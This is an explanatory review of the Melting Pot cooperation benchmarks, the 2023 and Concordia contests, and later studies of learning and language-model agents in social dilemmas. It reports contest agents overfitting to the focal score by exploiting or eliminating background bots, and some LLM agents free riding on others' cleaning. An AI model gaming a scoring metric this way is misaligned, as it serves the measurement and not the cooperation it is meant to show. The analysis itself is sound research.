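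Some of rookie's behaviour was hand-written as well. In *Territory*, its agents began by painting the middle of the wall on each of four sides, which let them recognise one another and direct their attacks elsewhere. The team had a similar plan for *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which agents would turn themselves blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were all of one kind. But the team had swapped the codes for red and blue in its software and did not notice until the last day of the contest. It did badly in that game as a result, but still finished second overall.

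Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam relied on reward shaping, which means rewarding agents during training for useful actions that earn nothing in the real game. In *Clean Up*, whenever any agent ate an apple, Tess-v1 rewarded the agents that had cleaned in the last ten steps. This taught them where to clean as well as how, since removing dirt in the wrong place produces no apples. MeltingTeam rewarded agents for each polluted square they cleaned, but less than for an apple, so that cleaning would not become their main aim. It also gave every agent the group's average reward, as DeepMind did with its prosocial agents.

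Both teams used PopArt, a technique that DeepMind suspected had changed its own results between 2021 and 2022. MeltingTeam found that it made learning faster and more stable, especially in *Territory*, where rewards could grow very quickly. But the learning rate in the Melting Pot 2.0 report was too high for their version, and agents trained at that rate never left their own rooms.

For *Prisoner's Dilemma*, MeltingTeam gave its agents a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other result, which produced agents that always cooperated. The team believed the best strategy was to cooperate with their own side and defect against the bots, as the scoring rule implies, but it could not see how a learner would tell the two apart from images alone. It chose cooperation because pure cooperators generally scored better than pure defectors.

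MeltingTeam also tried training against the bots from the public scenarios, but dropped this approach because it slowed training and brought no significant benefit. Teams that wrote rules by hand probably benefited more from access to the public scenarios, since they could adjust their programs after every test.

### How the agents treated the bots

The organisers examined how the top 12 teams' agents behaved, using videos and the background per-capita return, which had not counted towards the ranking. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones. This problem was especially severe for the hand-written entries.

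In a game like *Territory* some of this is unavoidable, because a wall claimed by a focal agent is one that a bot doesn't have. But Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which two focal agents went much further, working together to remove the only bot from the game and then sharing the land. Their cooperation improved their score, but the bot gained nothing from it.

The organisers judge a *Clean Up* example less harshly. The bots in this scenario start cleaning once a focal agent does. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, cleaned enough to set the bots to work, and then ate apples for the rest of the game. This strategy required an understanding of the bots' behaviour, which is part of what Melting Pot is supposed to test. The river stayed clean, but it is doubtful whether this counts as cooperation.

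The top two teams did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others, which fits rookie's account of its colour mistake.

To describe such differences, the organisers built a "capability profile" for each of eight teams. A profile has eight abilities: one for each game, and one each for resident scenarios, visitor scenarios, defence and flexibility. The model compares each ability a_j with the scenario's demand d_j, and multiplies the results to predict the score (a noise term is left out here):

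$$\text{predicted score} \approx \prod_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j-d_j)}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a team that lacks one necessary ability can't fully make up for it with the others. The top-ranked team was strong in visitor scenarios, defence and flexibility, but had the lowest ability of the eight teams in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Team 11 was weak in almost everything but was the best at *Allelopathic Harvest*.

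The organisers checked the profiles by fitting them to 90% of each team's results and predicting the rest. On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the profiles had a mean squared error of 0.025 (a typical error of about 0.16), compared with 0.042 (about 0.20) for always predicting the team's average. The 0.042 may be a misprint, since the eight teams' printed errors average 0.055, but the profiles do better either way. However, the average is an easy baseline to beat, and each test covered only about five scenarios per team. A standard machine-learning model trained on all the teams together reached a mean squared error of 0.012, but it does not produce a readable profile.

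### The organisers' verdict

Trivedi and colleagues call the contest a success. It drew a broad range of entrants, several teams beat the baselines, and the analysis found problems that are useful to know about. They also consider the learning agents' results significant progress in multi-agent reinforcement learning. That claim deserves some skepticism, because DeepMind had not tuned the baselines and the winning entry used no learning.

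The ranking looks solid. The 95% confidence intervals of the teams' scores hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers recalculated the scores without the top and bottom quarter of results. The recalculation made the gaps between teams much smaller, so part of the leaders' margin came from extreme results. These checks guard against luck and outliers, but they can't show that the top teams were the most cooperative, because both use the same focal return.

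The first of the organisers' three lessons was that hand-written agents overfitted to the focal score more than learning agents did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they had not taken hand-written agents into account. But the teams with learning agents showed little more restraint. Rookie added recognition signals by hand, Tess-v1 rewarded its *Territory* agents for eliminating other players, and MeltingTeam would have liked its agents to defect on the bots. Learning agents may have overfitted less only because recognising a teammate is hard to learn from pixels, in which case better learners would find the same loophole.

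As a second lesson, the organisers now think that ranking teams on each game separately, instead of on their average over games, would have stopped any team from winning by doing well in only a few. They also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended, and recommend making them more varied.

The third lesson is to use several measures of social welfare, which the organisers expect would have discouraged the antisocial strategies. The background per-capita return was already available, and adding the bots' rewards to those of the focal agents would have removed the incentive to defect on cooperative bots in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The organisers planned to apply these lessons in a successor for agents built on language models, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* of 2024.

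## Later studies: are the games real dilemmas, and do language models cooperate?

DeepMind and the contest organisers relied on games in which selfish play is supposed to hurt the group. Willis, Du and colleagues checked whether it does in three of Melting Pot's games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). They made the players share rewards and looked for the least sharing that would get selfish learners to cooperate.

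### How much sharing cooperation takes

Each player keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a game with n players, player i ends up with

$$R'_i = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

where R_i is the reward it earned in the game. At s = 1 every player is fully selfish. At s = 1/n every player receives the group's average reward, as DeepMind's prosocial agents did. The self-interest level is the largest s at which all players still do better by cooperating. If it is high, a little sharing is enough. If it is low, the temptation to be selfish is strong.

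If seven players share at s = 0.25, each keeps a quarter of its reward and gives 12.5% to each of the other six. A player then gets 0.25 points for an apple it eats and 0.125 for an apple anyone else eats. If cleaning the river means it eats one fewer apple, it still gains points overall when the others eat more than two extra apples as a result.

For simple games, researchers can calculate the self-interest level from the payoffs. Melting Pot's games are too complex for that, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They did five runs per game, and each player had its own network. They began with one selfish player, added more selfish players one by one, then kept training the full group while lowering s in steps. Starting from selfish agents made the test harder, because the agents had to unlearn old habits.

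In *Commons Harvest*, groups of two to four selfish players kept the apple patches alive, but groups of five to seven stripped them. A player that picks an apple gets the whole benefit, while slower regrowth hurts the whole group, so the player bears less of the loss when the group is larger. The table gives the average total reward of seven players near the point where sharing began to work.

| Fraction kept (s) | *Commons Harvest* | *Clean Up* |
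|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues chose the largest s whose result was not statistically worse than the best one. This puts the self-interest level at at least 0.29 but below 0.33 in *Commons Harvest*, and at least 0.25 but below 0.29 in *Clean Up*. The difference is weak evidence that *Clean Up* is the harder dilemma. The *Clean Up* result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, and the researchers rejected any s with a p-value below 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would have had the same range.

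The estimates also depend on how the agents start. In a second experiment, the agents had previously only played alone, so they had no selfish group habits to unlearn. They learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s than the estimated level, though more slowly.

In the same experiment, agents trained at the self-interest level did better in both games than agents that received the group's average. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents are less likely to become "lazy" when they keep more of their own reward. If so, DeepMind's prosocial agents may have shared more than they needed to, which may explain some of their poor scores.

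### The game that was not a dilemma

The third game, *Externality Mushrooms*, has five players, and its rules seem to create a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2 points split among all five players, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3 points split among everyone except the eater, and an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Eating reds seems to be the selfish choice and eating greens the cooperative one.

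Sharing rewards did not help in this game, and the total reward fell slightly. To find out why, Willis and colleagues mixed cooperators, which ate more of the green and blue mushrooms, with agents that ate almost only reds, in every proportion. The total was highest with one red-eater, so the game does not meet their definition of a dilemma, in which each additional cooperator raises the total. Agents were also generally better off individually as cooperators. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a player that eats greens will later receive its share of the reward when others eat greens.

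Agents trained in the full group from the start never discovered this, because the benefit arrives many steps after the choice. Agents that began alone did discover it, because a lone player gets the full 2 points for a green mushroom, and these agents kept eating greens as the group grew.

A group of red-eaters would score low in this game because it has not learned what is good for itself, though it would look selfish. A low Melting Pot score can therefore come from a conflict of interest or from a failure to learn, and the two need different remedies. *Commons Harvest* and *Clean Up* passed the same check, so the conflict in those games is real. Nobody appears to have run the check on most of the other substrates. Willis and colleagues used the games without the held-out bots, so their results concern the incentives and not how agents treat unfamiliar agents.

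### The Concordia contest

The 2023 contest's successor, held in 2024, kept the unfamiliar partners but replaced the coloured grids with text. In Concordia, a simulation framework from Google DeepMind, each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. A program called the game master, also built on a language model, decides what happens next. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025).

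The contest had five kinds of scenario:

- *Pub Coordination*: friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- *Haggling*: merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- *Labor Collective Action*: workers decide whether to strike. A big enough strike raises everyone's wages, but a worker who stays on the job keeps earning.
- *Reality Show*: contestants talk, then play games such as *Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Stag Hunt*.
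- *State Formation*: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers satisfied.

All teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. Teams wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the prompts. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The final used 14 held-out scenarios, and the best agents were then matched with one another in a further round. Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in one place and six in others.

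The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Results varied widely, and the average came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did clearly better than a ready-made baseline called the "rational agent".

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each kind of scenario with the skills it should require. Having to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate and discourage antisocial behaviour each lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The top agents were better than the baseline mainly at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

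These numbers are weak evidence of what language models can do in general, because Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to it, including agents losing track of their goals and producing output that made no sense.

The new scoring fixed one of the problems from 2023, when huge margins in a few games could lift a team's ranking. Concordia's organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo, the chess rating system, which depends on who beat whom, not by how much. They tried three other ranking methods, and the same three agents were the top three each time.

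The organisers did not take up the advice to measure social welfare in several ways. The formal protocol describes a score based on how many players cooperate, but the ranking used each agent's own return. As in 2023, the organisers relied on choosing scenarios in which cooperating usually benefits the agent. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour, and an agent that did so would have gained. Overfitting also remained a problem, with several participants reporting that their agents had scored markedly higher on the public scenarios than in the final.

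### Small models trained as players

Concordia's agents could not learn from playing, because the model was fixed. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained four language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters to play *Clean Up*, the cooking game *Overcooked* and a version of *Commons Harvest*.

Without training, and with only basic moves such as turning or firing a beam, the models scored zero in all three games. In *Clean Up*, one model chose to fire its cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and never turned to face the dirt. Mao and Perrault therefore let each agent choose from larger actions that were possible at that moment, such as "clean dirt" at a given spot, and ordinary code carried out its choice. Each agent also had its own small set of trainable weights on top of the shared model, and learned from the team's total reward.

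Averaged over five runs per model, the trained teams collected 60 to 106 apples in *Clean Up* and 85 to 116 in *Commons Harvest*, depending on the model. In *Clean Up*, the agents divided the work without being told to. In the run Mao and Perrault examined, three ate, three cleaned and one hardly moved. When all seven agents shared one set of trainable weights, they could not maintain different roles and collected almost nothing.

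Melting Pot's random draw would penalise these fixed roles, because four focal agents drawn from the seven would lack either cleaners or eaters about 21% of the time. Mao and Perrault used Melting Pot's games but not its held-out scenarios, so their agents were never drawn this way or tested with unfamiliar agents.

Mao and Perrault mainly conclude that reward is an unreliable sign of cooperation. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, the team scored well although one cook did nearly all the work and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, the same training method produced real cooperation. In *Commons Harvest*, the untrained model with the menu stripped all six patches by about step 200, while the trained team still had about 2.5 patches left at step 400. Mao and Perrault call the reward in that game nearly flat, but it rose from 77 to 98 apples,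 or 28%, so the score reflected part of the change.

Because these agents learned from the team's reward, the experiment can't show whether language models cooperate when each has its own interests.

### Larger models with their own interests

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested that with eight recent models. They built new versions of *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest* with hidden rules, and used none of Melting Pot's scenarios or bots. In *OpenCleanup*, an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order to clean a particular kind of waste, and the agents have to find out which 7 of the 16 possible pairs work. In *OpenHarvest*, the value of an apple and how fast it regrows depend on its colour and ripeness.

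Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules and kept notes from one trial to the next. Each was told to maximise its own score, and they could not talk to one another. In most experiments, all five were copies of the same model.

Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with the effective number of cleaners:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

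Here s_i is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. If five agents clean equally, the result is 5. If one does half the work and two others a quarter each, it is about 2.7.

This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. That could mean the agents were specialising, which is harmless, or that more of them were free riding. The total amount of cleaning helps distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high and continued to earn well. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Some agents had written in their notes that they could leave cleaning the river to others.

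In *OpenHarvest*, every team emptied the orchard before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average return of 13.5 per agent, followed by GPT-6-Sol with 10.2. The other six scored between 8.3 and 9.3, close to the score of a simple program that eats every apple as soon as it can. Knowing the rules made little difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had learned as many of the apples' values as Claude (76%) but took only 37% of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with Claude's 72%.

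Guo and colleagues also put five different models in the same game, which is closer to Melting Pot's test with strangers. In *OpenCleanup*, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any same-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In *OpenHarvest*, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw the others take them, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as with the weaker models.

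Claude's restraint therefore depended on its partners. That may be a sensible response to greedy neighbours, and Melting Pot's designers wanted agents to adapt in this way. But each experiment covered only three sets of hidden rules per game. And because all the players were adapting at once, with no fixed bots, it is hard to say how much better an agent could have done.

### Recent scores on the original scenarios

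In 2024, the organisers of the 2023 contest judged that Melting Pot was still unsolved. Nobody appears to have published scores for the whole suite since then, but several papers cover parts of it.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a training method that makes an agent more likely to help another player if their dealings have gone well, and less likely if they have gone badly. On the two original scenarios for the open version of *Commons Harvest*, its agents averaged 1.63 on the scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter scores 1. No other method averaged more than 0.94.

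The score of 1.63 is less impressive than it looks, because exploiters do poorly in this game. In one scenario that Leibo and colleagues reported in 2021, the exploiter collected 16.1 apples, the same as ordinary selfish agents, while the best prosocial group collected 24.5. The score also comes from the best of ten training runs. Still, the agents kept more patches alive for longer than agents using the standard methods did, so they had learned some restraint.

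Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, tested one original scenario from each of six games. Their method generates part of an agent's network from the behaviour of the players around it. It had the highest average score in all six, with 233 points in *Clean Up* against 152 for the next best method. In *Stag Hunt* it led by 14.6 to 13.7, which is well within the variation between runs. They compared it with three other methods for adapting to new partners but not with DeepMind's baselines, so the results do not show how much the field has progressed since 2022.

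Language models have also faced the original bots. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested an agent on 30 scenarios from four games. The agent guesses the other players' strategies, and it was not told which ones to expect. Yang, Jeong and colleagues used three official bots in a mining game that they had cut down to two players (*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, October 2026). Their agents learned to estimate where an unseen partner was and what it would do next, and had the highest average of the methods compared.

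*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) lists a return of 100% in *Clean Up*, but this does not mean that the agents solved the game. Another method in the same comparison gets exactly 0% in every game shown, so the scale seems to run from the worst method to the best.

Other researchers now use Melting Pot for purposes unrelated to cooperation with strangers. *ActionParty* (2026) adapted its games to train a model that generates video of multi-player games. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three of the games to test whether game characters with different personalities behave in recognisably different ways.
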